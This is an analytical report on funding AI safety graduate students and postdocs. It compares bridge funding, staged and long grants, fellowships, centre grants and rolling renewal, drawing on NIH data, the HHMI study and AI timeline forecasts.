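The study's data end in 2018, and late payments at NIH have since become far more common. NIH approves a multi-year grant once but releases the money each year, normally after a routine progress report. In fiscal year 2023, 912 of these payments were more than 60 days late, according to *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (Scott and Ross, 2026). In 2025 the number was 2.9 times as high, and as of June, the 2026 number was on course to be higher still. Thirty-nine grants ended in 2025 after a long wait for a yearly payment that never came.

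A PI can therefore have a funding gap in the middle of a five-year award. Duke's scheme covers awards that have ended or are about to end, so it isn't designed for such gaps. An AI safety group with yearly payments from Schmidt Sciences would have a similar problem if a decision came late, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

Universities also can't rely on renewals as much as before. NIH made 24% fewer R01 awards in 2025 than expected, according to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF. In such a year, fewer of the labs a university bridges will probably win new grants. For the labs that don't, the university will have paid for a few more months of work before the same layoffs.

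The University of Oregon responded by creating a separate programme, the *Research Resilience Critical UO Investments and Priorities Funding Program*, for research that no longer fits the usual conditions and may have no federal support for several years. Departments propose what to save, and deans rank the requests.

Johns Hopkins, which receives more federal research money than any other American university, had to expand its bridge funding within a year. In 2025 it offered up to $100,000 to researchers whose federal money was late but likely to arrive, and up to $150,000 to those whose awards the government had terminated, Higher Ed Dive reported. Half of each sum had to come from matching funds. In 2026 it replaced a $12.5 million programme with one worth $60 million a year for two years, and raised the limit to $250,000 per researcher, according to The Baltimore Banner.

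Johns Hopkins also dropped the requirement that departments pay a share, because most of them were short of money. Cost sharing works when one lab in a department has a funding gap, but when many have gaps at once, the department can't pay its share and the PIs with the greatest need may be unable to apply. The university is paying for the new fund partly by cutting central administration by 10% and construction by nearly 20%.

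Johns Hopkins told The Baltimore Banner that donors had legally restricted most of its endowment to particular purposes, and that it could not spend the principal as a reserve. But it was using some flexible income from the endowment to support research.

Few universities can match these sums. Houston's entire bridge fund for 2025–26 was $200,000, enough for two awards at Duke's maximum. The Rice Thresher's *Rice launches alternative funding program amid federal research cuts* (2025) describes a new scheme at Rice University that splits the cost among the central administration, the school, the department and the PI. Maryland's two main research campuses will share $7.5 million over three years for students, postdocs and junior faculty affected by the cuts, according to Maryland Today's *$8.75M Investment Supports Research Resilience Amid Challenging Federal Funding Environment*.

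All this makes it harder for an AI safety PI to get bridge funding, even at a university with a generous scheme. A dean with limited money must choose between a two-year philanthropic project and labs that have brought in federal overhead for decades.

### What carries over to AI safety

No one appears to have measured what funding gaps do to students and postdocs in AI safety. The finding most likely to carry over is that faculty kept their jobs because the university employed them long-term, while the delay hurt people on temporary contracts. Computer science has the same split between long-term and temporary contracts.

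The effect on careers could be quite different in AI safety, because AI companies hire the same people. Biologists who lost a postdoc position during the study period seldom moved to better-paid jobs in industry. Machine learning postdocs can often make that move, and might earn several times as much. A funding gap in AI safety may therefore do less financial harm to researchers than Tham and colleagues found, but make it harder for universities to keep them through even a short delay. Those who leave for a company may still work on AI safety, depending on what they are hired to do.

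Short grants also need more renewals, and each renewal can be late. If renewals were late 20% of the time, as Tham and colleagues found at NIH, a PhD student who needed two would have a 36% chance of at least one gap, even if both applications succeeded. AI safety funders may be faster or slower than NIH, so the 20% is only an illustration.

There is some reason to think AI safety funders are faster than the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An NIH R01 application typically takes eight to 20 months to produce any money. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks, but that was only the first step.

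### Bridge money from AI safety funders

No AI safety funder appears to run a standing bridge scheme for university groups. The nearest example is Open Philanthropy's emergency call after the FTX Future Fund collapsed. Its *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* was open to people and organisations that had not received all the money the fund had promised them, and to those that had received it but wanted to set it aside in case they had to return it.

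Applicants had no assurance of help. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, the funder judged their requests by the same standard as any other application to its programmes on long-term risks. A researcher whose grant FTX had already approved had to win approval again. Open Philanthropy did its own review, whereas a university bridge scheme relies on a favourable review from another funder.

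Open Philanthropy later reported grants of $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees with their career plans. It recorded grants to organisations separately, so the total was higher. The published figure doesn't show how many recipients were at universities.

Fast grants can also fill a gap, even if the funder designed them for something else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives volunteers their own budgets, from which they can recommend grants at any time of year. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* describes these grants as faster than its main funding rounds. In 2026, a Speculation Grant also guarantees that the fund will consider the applicant in a main round, which is expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in total. A PI could use the small grant to keep a postdoc while waiting for a decision on the larger one, much as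 they would use university bridge funding.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for PhD students in David Krueger's lab in 2021, is closing. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* allocates about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applications and other projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor. The fund has passed many open applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform that plans a funding round roughly every three months. A group that needs money before its next grant could apply there, but would compete with new organisations and independent researchers.

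The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000. That would easily support a student or postdoc for six months. But EA Funds, which runs it, mainly wants to support early-stage projects, and an established lab waiting for a renewal isn't a good fit. The fund hasn't yet promised a response time. It does warn that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a safer option, such as a secure job or a PhD, though a PhD is not so safe for a student whose supervisor's grant has just lapsed.

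Funders can also face interruptions. The AI Safety Fund, a pool of over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropies, lost its first manager when the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The fund survived, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names further recipients.

A funder could remove much of the uncertainty by bridging its own grantees. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* suggests that NIH explore this for labs with a single R01. NIH would keep paying for up to six months after the grant expired, and could deduct the money from any renewal. For an AI safety student at $90,000 a year, six months would cost $45,000. If 80% of renewals succeeded, and the funder deducted the money from each, the average cost per student would be $9,000. Students whose renewals failed would have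 six months to find another supervisor or a teaching post.

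## The case for short grants and the evidence on longer ones

Short grants leave universities to find the money for years of stipends and salaries, but funders have good reasons to keep grants short. The strength of those reasons depends mostly on how much a funder can learn about a researcher in two years and how soon AI will change the work that a PhD student is training to do.

### What a funder gains by paying for two years

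A short grant lets the funder see some work before paying for more. AI safety funders often back young researchers with unproven ideas, and many of these projects will fail. A funder that stops after two years has spent $180,000 on a student whose whole PhD would have cost $450,000, and it can spend the other $270,000 on somebody else. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, suggest this kind of staged investment as one reason large American research universities receive so few long grants. The median grant at those universities lasts three years, and grants of more than six years are very rare.

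The subject also changes quickly. A student who started in autumn 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, will finish in 2027 at the median pace. Newer models may by now have settled the questions in that student's first proposal or made them irrelevant. A funder making two-year grants could have moved its money to new questions twice in that time. A five-year award can be just as flexible if it supports a person and lets the topic change, but many funders pay for a stated project.

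Long awards also commit more of a funder's future budgets. Suppose a funder has $4.5 million a year and supports 50 students at $90,000 each. With five-year awards, it takes on ten new students a year and still owes $9 million after paying this year's bills. With two-year awards, it takes on 25 and owes $2.25 million.

If the funder's budget halves to $2.25 million, it has to break some of its promises under the five-year plan, because the 40 continuing students need $3.6 million next year. Under the two-year plan, it can pay every continuing student in full if it takes on nobody new. Government bodies often can't count on next year's budget, and philanthropies depend on their donors' fortunes. A funder could set aside the full $450,000 for each student at the start, but much of that money would sit unused for years.

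### How soon AI might do a PhD student's work

A student who applies to American programmes in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and, at the median pace, finish in mid-2033. Some people expect AI to do much of the field's research before then.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees about a 30% chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, May 2026). About 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave October 2032 as the date of the "first general AI system" in the site's July 2026 list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

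The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The median expert expects AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expects it in 2047.

| Source | Event | Date | Stage of a PhD that starts in autumn 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher (a company target) | March 2028 | First year |
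| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor without people | Roughly 60% chance by end of 2028 | Second year |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Sixth year |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | 14 years after graduation |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 | 17 years after graduation |

The last two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's panel gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree by then that AGI exists. Multiplying the figures is crude, but it gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's definition is also demanding, since AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

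OpenAI could therefore meet its target and the experts' median could still be right. A system might do AI research in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant in 2040. For someone deciding whether to fund a PhD in AI safety, the arrival of AI that can do AI research matters more, because a system that can do alignment research competes with the student whether or not it counts as AGI.

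Both ends of the range are open to doubt. OpenAI has set a target rather than made a forecast, and it has commercial reasons to sound ambitious. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. At the other end, the Forecasting Research Institute warns in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

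The effective cost of a graduate depends on the funder's view of these dates. If a graduate costs $450,000 and the funder sees a 20% chance that AI will make a new graduate's research redundant before 2033, it in effect pays $562,500 for each graduate the field still needs. At a 60% chance, it pays $1.125 million.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a more general argument for concentrating on the near term in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). He argues that when the timing of a danger is uncertain, people should give extra weight to the chance that it comes early, because more people will be available to work on it if it comes late. A two-year grant to a postdoc who can start next month fits that advice well.

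### What a funder loses by training nobody

A funder that pays only for trained people relies on someone else to train them. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord accepts that work on a specific danger is usually better done when the danger is close, because people then understand it better. But he argues that growing a field is more valuable early, because the people who join can do more work later. By his reasoning, funding a PhD place is a good way to have more researchers in the 2030s, though a poor way to answer this year's technical question.

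Some of this holds even if AI progress is fast, because PhD students do useful work before they graduate. Computer science students often start publishing in their second year, so even if decisive progress arrives in 2030, the funder will have had a year or two of research. But it will also have paid for some coursework, and a postdoc would have produced more in the same time.

Another reply is that governments and courts need advice from people whom AI companies don't employ, and those companies employ many of the field's researchers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly calls for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Universities can employ and train these evaluators, and a tenured professor is harder to silence than a contractor. However, non-profits can also do this, often faster, so the argument supports funding independent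 experts more clearly than it supports funding five-year PhDs. It is also weaker for a professor whose group needs a new grant from an AI company every two years.

Informed people disagree widely about how fast AI will progress, so it seems reasonable to hedge. If progress is fast, the $270,000 for years three to five of a student's PhD could have paid for more than two years of a postdoc's time immediately. If progress is slow and the funder has trained nobody, it will need five or six years to train new researchers. A funder could hedge by giving short grants to postdocs and advanced students and reserving part of its budget to support new students until they finish their PhDs.

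### Ten five-year awards or sixteen two-year awards

Even a funder that wants to train new students may prefer to pay in stages. With $4.5 million, it can fund ten five-year awards at $450,000 each, or it can make sixteen two-year awards for $2.88 million and then fund six of those students for three more years for $1.62 million. Both plans pay for 50 student-years.

The staged plan produces six finished PhDs instead of ten, unless the other ten students find money elsewhere. It can still be better if the six are much better researchers than ten students chosen at the start would have been.

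Suppose a quarter of new students will turn out to be strong researchers, but nobody can identify them on arrival. On average, the ten five-year awards would support 2.5 strong students to the end, while the sixteen two-year awards would start with four. Reviewers who could identify strong students perfectly after two years would keep nearly all of them, while reviewers choosing at random would keep only 1.5 on average.

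| Share of students who are strong | Ten five-year awards | Sixteen then six, perfect review | Sixteen then six, review no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

The figures are the average number of strong students whom the funder supports to the end of a PhD.

To match the ten long awards, the review has to keep 62.5% (ten-sixteenths) of the strong students. Choosing at random would keep 37.5%. A good review gives the largest proportional gain when strong students are rare. If a tenth of students are strong, a perfect review supports about 60% more of them than the long awards do, but if half are strong, it supports only about 16% more. Once 60% or more are strong, even a perfect review can't support more of them than the long awards do, because the funder has only six places to give.

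Staging looks better if the students who lose their funding can finish anyway. If four of the ten who lose it do so, the staged plan also leads to ten PhDs, and it has tried out sixteen people. But supporting all ten of those students until they finish would cost $2.7 million, which a department with a five-year guarantee would have to pay. Some of the funder's gain from staging is therefore a cost moved to universities.

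A funder can also stage its awards but cut fewer students at the review. The same $4.5 million pays for thirteen two-year awards and eight continuations, so five students lose their funding instead of ten. But to match ten long awards, reviewers have to keep 77% of the strong students, compared with the 62% they would keep by choosing at random.

All these figures are based on the assumptions that students behave the same way under both plans and that the funder can judge two full years of work. In practice the funder would have to decide after about 18 months so that students had time to make other arrangements, and American PhD students spend much of that time on courses and qualifying exams.

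### What a review after two years can see

There is some evidence that early results are informative. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) includes an analysis of older federal grants, including some that started in 2011, 2015 and 2020. About half of the National Science Foundation grants had produced at least half of their eventual publications within two years, but only about a third of the NIH grants had. For both agencies, grants with more early publications also had more in the long run.

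This only slightly strengthens the case for staging. Papers published in the first year of a grant often report work that the group began before the money arrived, so early output partly reflects how active the group already was. A new PhD student has no such earlier work to publish. Paper counts also weakly predict whether someone will do important research.

Reviewers may also wrongly favor safer research. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined which NIH grants were renewed. They measured a grant's risk in four ways: whether its results were extremely good or bad, how much its papers disrupted earlier work, how far it moved from the investigator's previous research, and how much it differed from the rest of the field. On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed markedly less often, even after adjustment for differences between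 investigators, institutions and grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Azoulay had described research on the same question that used data from 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, and proposed randomised trials of ways to reduce the penalty. The data come entirely from biomedicine, and a small AI safety funder with a few specialist staff may judge risk differently from an NIH panel. But if its reviews had the same bias, the sixteen-then-six plan would tend to drop the students with the most unusual ideas, which are often the ideas a funder most wants to try.

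In another paper for Brookings (2023), Stephan and Franzoni discuss the R21, a small NIH grant that usually lasts up to two years. Researchers often use one to prepare for a larger application, so they have a strong incentive to publish quickly. Stephan and Franzoni think an award of that size and length is unlikely to encourage risky research. A two-year AI safety grant gives a PI much the same incentive, since the next application is due well before the grant ends.

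### Why tolerating early failure can encourage exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) presents a formal model of this problem, in which a person works for two periods and can succeed or fail in each. The person can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one whose chance of success is unknown. The new method is less likely to work the first time, but if it does, it becomes the better choice for the second period. If it fails, the person goes back to the familiar method.

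Call the familiar method's chance of success p, the new method's chance on the first attempt q, and its chance after one success r. Using the familiar method twice gives 2p successes on average. Exploring gives q + qr + (1 − q)p. Exploring is therefore better when

q ≥ p / (1 + r − p).

Suppose a familiar method works half the time and a new one either always works or never does, so p = 0.5 and r = 1. The new method is worth trying if its chance of working is at least one in three. At 35%, exploring gives 1.025 successes on average, compared with 1 for the familiar method.

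Suppose a funder reviews the work after the first period and ends the grant if there has been no success. The familiar method then gives 0.75 successes on average, and trying the new one gives 0.70. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will choose the familiar method, even though trying the new one was better without the review.

In this example, the review changes the choice only for ideas in a narrow range, those with a chance of success between 33% and 37.5%. With three periods and a single review after the first, the range is wider, from 25% to 33%. Exploration is more valuable over a longer horizon because the researcher has more time to use what they learn from the first attempt. An early review therefore does more damage to long projects than to short ones.

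Manso's full model adds an employer who can't watch the work directly and a worker who may do nothing. The employer can best encourage exploration by tolerating or even rewarding early failure and paying well for later success. Someone who fails first and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds first and then fails. The employer also has to commit to the arrangement in advance and give prompt feedback.

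This doesn't support funding without conditions, because a worker with a fixed income and no prospect of reward has little reason to make an effort. Manso also finds that the threat of dismissal can help exploration by discouraging people from doing nothing, or hurt it by pushing them towards conventional methods. Applied to research grants, the model suggests a lenient early review and a strict later one. Manso wrote it with company executives in mind, but a PhD student already has a strong reason to succeed in the long run, because the thesis and papers determine the next job.

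Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Thirty people chose whether to look for gold on a familiar mountain, try an unexplored one or stay at home. In the main version of the game, 24 of the 30 chose the unexplored mountain when their pay depended only on what they found in the second of two periods. Nine chose it when their pay depended on both periods, and three when they received a fixed wage.

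In a second experiment, people ran a simulated lemonade stand and could either adjust the previous manager's strategy or look for a better location. Among those paid only for second-half profits, 80% ended in the best location. When Ederer and Manso told another group that the experiment would stop early if first-half profits were too low, the share was 45%. It was about 65% in a third group, which would receive a payment if the experiment stopped early.

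The lemonade stand resembles a staged grant fairly closely, and the payment on stopping resembles a few months of money for a student whose grant isn't renewed. But these were short games for small sums, with people in the gold experiment earning an average of $33 for a 50-minute session, so they are weak evidence of how somebody would choose a thesis topic.

### What happened to Howard Hughes investigators

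The best-known evidence from working scientists concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports selected biomedical researchers at their own universities. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final journal version 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who depended mainly on NIH grants.

Azoulay and colleagues open with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to support three projects. One was to develop a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers thought that project had almost no chance and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. If he had been reviewed after two years, he might have had much less to show. But we can't tell from one success how many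 similar gambles failed, so the comparison of whole groups is more useful.

The study compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes at the start of their careers. Azoulay and colleagues removed four investigators and 45 prize winners who had no close match in the other group. They then weighted the remaining prize winners to resemble the investigators before appointment, and compared how much each group's output changed.

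| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | Up 39% |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | Up 55% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | Up 97% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's previous worst | Up 35% |

The investigators had more big successes and more failures, which is consistent with their taking more risks. They also moved further from their earlier topics and worked on newer ones.

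The estimates are imprecise. For the most cited 1% of papers, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 215%. A simpler comparison over time, without the weighting, gives an increase of 44%.

The two groups' output was much the same for the first three years after appointment, and the investigators began to pull ahead only after four or five years. A funder that had compared the groups after two years would have found no benefit and might have cancelled the programme.

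About 15.5% of HHMI investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28.3% of those who remained lost it at the second. Publications clearly affected the second decision but not the first, which is close to the pattern Manso recommends. Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

Length can't take all the credit, because the two kinds of funding differed in many other ways:

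| | HHMI investigator | Standard NIH research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically five years | Typically three years |
| First review | Lenient | The same as any other |
| If not renewed | Two more years of declining support | Money stops |
| Feedback | From eminent scientists | Some, of varying quality |
| What the money supports | A person | A stated project |

HHMI funding was also generous and prestigious. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, so part of the effect may have come from larger budgets. They argue that prestige probably explains little of it. HHMI chose people who were already doing exceptionally well, and its judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new, a possibility the statistical adjustments can't fully rule out.

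In the study, HHMI investigators had trained an average of 1.1 students or postdocs who later won one of the early-career prizes, compared with 0.2 for the prize winners in the comparison group. The difference is suggestive, but it doesn't show that long grants improve training, because ambitious trainees may have sought out HHMI laboratories.

Most of the investigators were close to a tenure decision when HHMI appointed them. An AI safety funder that copied HHMI's five-year terms but not the freedom, feedback or budget might get a much smaller effect, and Azoulay and colleagues doubt that anyone could expand the HHMI model cheaply.

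### What professors would do with a longer grant

Ideally, a researcher would isolate the effect of grant length by giving scientists real grants of random lengths. Myers and Tham considered that too expensive and asked professors about hypothetical grants instead. Between October 2022 and March 2023, they emailed 131,672 people at about 150 large American universities. Only 3.33% completed the survey, leaving a sample of 4,175 professors who did research.

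In the first experiment, Myers and Tham asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant of a random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years. The professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger existing projects, and more accurate results.

Doubling a grant's length made professors less concerned with speed, cutting the share who chose faster work by about four percentage points from an average of 36%. On average, length had no clear effect on willingness to take risks, but the effect of doubling the length was about seven points larger for professors with tenure than for those without. Myers and Tham conclude that longer grants encourage risk only among people who already have a secure job.

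That would be discouraging for a funder that wants to help new faculty take risks. A longer grant doesn't postpone the tenure decision, and an assistant professor needs publications by then. Some evidence from Europe points the other way. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues, which found that early-career winners of European Research Council grants were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, while established winners were not. The study compared grant winners with unsuccessful applicants, so it doesn't show whether a longer grant would have been better than a shorter one.

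Myers and Tham describe all their effects as small. A realistic change in a grant's size or length, which they put at 15% to 30%, shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Their estimates imply that moving from two years to five, a 150% increase, would cut the share who prioritise speed by about five points, and that the difference between tenured and untenured professors on risk would be about nine points. Those effects are larger, but they wouldn't radically change how a group works.

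In the second experiment, Myers and Tham asked professors how much money they would give up for a longer grant. Each professor saw a shorter grant with a stated value and a longer one without, then named the value that would make the longer grant equally attractive. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for one more year, with estimates from $34,000 to $57,000 depending on how Myers and Tham treated extreme answers. The shorter grants averaged about $780,000, so an extra year was worth only 4% to 7% of that amount.

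Myers and Tham model a grant's value to a professor as A^γ × D^(1 − γ), where A is the amount, D is the length in years, and γ is the weight on the amount. They estimate γ at roughly 0.8, so a 1% increase in the amount is worth nearly four times as much to a professor as a 1% increase in the length.

With their full-sample estimate of 0.77, the formula implies that the average professor would be equally happy with $180,000 over two years or about $136,000 over five. But $136,000 pays for only a year and a half of a PhD student. The experiment varied money and time separately, whereas a funder that supports a student for five years instead of two has to provide another $270,000. Longer grants are usually larger in practice, and among real grants to these universities, an extra year went with about $500,000 more. So the low value that professors put on time alone is weak evidence of how much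 they would value a full five-year award.

The low response rate is a concern, although Myers and Tham did more than most survey researchers to check it. Respondents and non-respondents had similar grants and publications. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the rewards and reminders, which raised completion from 1.9% to 4.5%, and used that variation to adjust for people who were reluctant to answer. The adjustment made little difference. The survey can't show what professors would do with real money, and only 703 respondents worked in engineering, mathematics and related fields.

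Professors are also the wrong people to ask about some of the risk, because students and postdocs bear most of it when a grant ends. Myers and Tham predicted that professors who could easily raise money elsewhere would care less about grant length, and the answers supported this. Nobody appears to have offered students or postdocs the same choice, and they might well give up far more than $50,000 of the group's money for another year.

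## Designs for longer and renewable awards

Besides offering longer project grants, a funder can give students and postdocs more security by paying students directly, supporting a whole research centre, helping a university create a permanent post, or promising plenty of notice before it stops funding. The most important terms in each case are when the funder may withdraw and who then pays the people who remain.

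### Fellowships that follow the student

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, chooses students rather than projects to fund. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and pay a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada. They also include a $10,000 fund for costs such as travel and computing. FLI lists 15 fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025.

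At UT Austin's 2022 tuition rate, five years of stipend and tuition would cost FLI about $256,000. Five years on a project grant would cost about $470,000, because the grant also covers fringe benefits and full indirect costs.

A supervisor can take on a fellow without first winning a grant, and the fellow can choose a supervisor for the research rather than the money. But strong applicants often get a funded offer from a university anyway, in which case the fellowship mostly saves the university money. FLI limits this by accepting applications from existing PhD students only if they would not otherwise have funding to work on the subject.

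FLI also discourages fellows from joining companies that are racing to build AGI and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. It counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them. Fellows agree to give half of their gross pay to charity if they take a job at one of these companies within two years of finishing. This may help universities keep people they have trained, but it could deter applicants who want the option of joining these companies.

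The Future of Life Institute (FLI) will take no fellowship applications in autumn 2026. Its *Fellowships* describes this as a pause to reassess the programme and gives no timetable for a return. The notice doesn't mention current fellows, though a student who began a five-year fellowship in autumn 2025 would need the money until summer 2030. Nothing in the notice suggests that FLI will stop paying current fellows, but FLI hasn't publicly confirmed that it will continue.

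The pause also covers FLI's postdoctoral fellowships, which pay $80,000 a year and include a $10,000 research fund (Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*). The support lasts up to three years (University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*), long enough for a typical postdoc contract. FLI names only four postdoctoral fellows.

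Open Philanthropy ran a similar programme for PhD students in AI and machine learning. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021) announced up to five years of support, with renewal possible after that. Each year, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for research expenses. Unlike FLI, Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding. According to Rutgers GradFund, support ran through the fifth year of the PhD, so a student who joined in year three could expect three years of funding.

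| Class | Open Philanthropy fellows | Total over five years | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1.135M | $162,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2.325M | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2.3M | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1.0M | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1.84M | $167,000 |

The totals are estimates from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, and its matching pages for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 classes. The averages are calculated.

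Across the five classes, 40 students shared about $8.6 million, an average of $215,000 each. That is less than half of the $450,000 in the opening example, partly because some fellows joined late in their PhDs. Adam Gleave, in the class of 2022, was already in his fifth year. FLI also paid half the cost for five of that year's 11 fellows. More than 380 people competed for the ten places in 2020.

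Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no class after 2022, and the funder doesn't appear to have explained why. The budget for the 2022 class covered five years, so some fellows could still be drawing on it in 2027. A funder can close this kind of programme without cutting off current fellows, as long as it still pays what it promised them.

If the funder does keep them, the remaining risk is small. A student who takes the American median of 5.7 years to finish needs about $63,000 more after a five-year fellowship ends, and the supervisor or department will usually have to find it.

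### Centre grants

A centre grant supports a whole group for several years and lets its leaders decide whom to hire. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject.

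In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to CHAI for another five years. The total, updated in April 2024, is $11,955,246. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual rate of the launch grant. CHAI was to use the money to expand its research and student training. If it spent everything on PhD students at $90,000 a year, it could pay for about 26 five-year PhDs, but a centre also needs postdocs, staff and computing.

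A five-year grant can fund a full five-year PhD only for students who start when the grant does. If a centre admits two students every autumn of the grant, the first pair will have finished when it ends, but the other eight will still need a combined 20 years of support. That would cost $1.8 million, or 40% of the total for all ten PhDs.

A centre could avoid this by admitting all its students in the first year, but taking nobody new for the next four years would be a poor way to build a field. It is more practical for the funder to decide on renewal in year three or four. CHAI's second grant, which runs for five years, ends in 2026, so students admitted in 2024 or 2025 will depend on a further renewal or on other money.

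The funder can also add money partway through a grant. In 2019, three years into its launch grant, CHAI received another $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*.

A centre's director can move people between projects, so a single failed project needn't put anyone out of a job. But everyone's funding depends on a single renewal decision.

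### Start-up packages, chairs and faculty lines

A funder can also use a limited sum to start something that the university will keep. One example is the start-up packages in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, though the call did not set a separate amount for them.

Open Philanthropy encouraged people on the academic job market to apply even if they might choose industry. A candidate who had been promised a package could be more attractive to a department that can pay a salary but has little money for students. The department would still have to create or fill the post, and the candidate would need new grants once the package ran out.

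The Long-Term Future Fund's grant to David Krueger's group at Cambridge worked in the same way, since the university paid his salary. If a donor instead pays the salary for a few years, the university must fund the post afterwards. An endowment covers most of that cost. If the university spends 4% of the endowment each year, about $3.2 million would permanently pay an assistant professor's median salary of $129,000, not including benefits or raises.

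An endowed PhD place would produce graduates slowly. At a 4% payout, $2.25 million yields $90,000 a year, which would support one student at a time and produce one graduate every five years. The same sum would pay for five complete PhDs starting now. A donor who thinks AI may soon do much of the field's research should prefer the five students, while one who wants universities to have independent experts in 2050 has more reason to choose the endowment.

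It isn't clear whether any AI safety donor has endowed a chair or paid for the first years of a faculty line on these terms.

### Rolling renewal

Under a rolling award, the funder decides whether to fund later years well before the current money runs out. It might promise a student three years at the start, then use a review in year two to decide on years four and five. If the funder declines to renew the award after a review at 20 months, the student has 16 months of support left to find a teaching post, another supervisor or a job.

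In the example of the student who costs $90,000 a year, a two-year grant followed by two separate applications, each with an 80% chance of success, left an expected shortfall of $68,400. Promising three years, with one 80% decision on the last two, reduces the expected shortfall to $36,000 (20% of $180,000) and raises the chance of funding the whole PhD from 64% to 80%.

A longer notice period protects a group even better. Suppose a group has five students and admits one each year, and its funder announces at the end of an academic year that it will stop funding the group. One student has just finished, and the other four need one, two, three and four more years. The group admits nobody else.

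| Notice from the funder | Student-years without funding | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $900,000 |
| One year | 6 | $540,000 |
| Two years | 3 | $270,000 |
| Three years | 1 | $90,000 |

Two years of notice removes 70% of the cost. It also means the shortfall falls on the students with the most time to adapt, since anyone with two years or less left can finish on the money already promised.

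To keep the notice period at two years, the funder has to add a year of support at every annual review. If its own income falls, it can't cut spending on existing students for two years. A long notice period also doesn't help reviewers identify good research.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute provides a close precedent in biomedicine by giving investigators it doesn't renew two years of declining support. No AI safety funder is known to have used a rolling award in the form described here.

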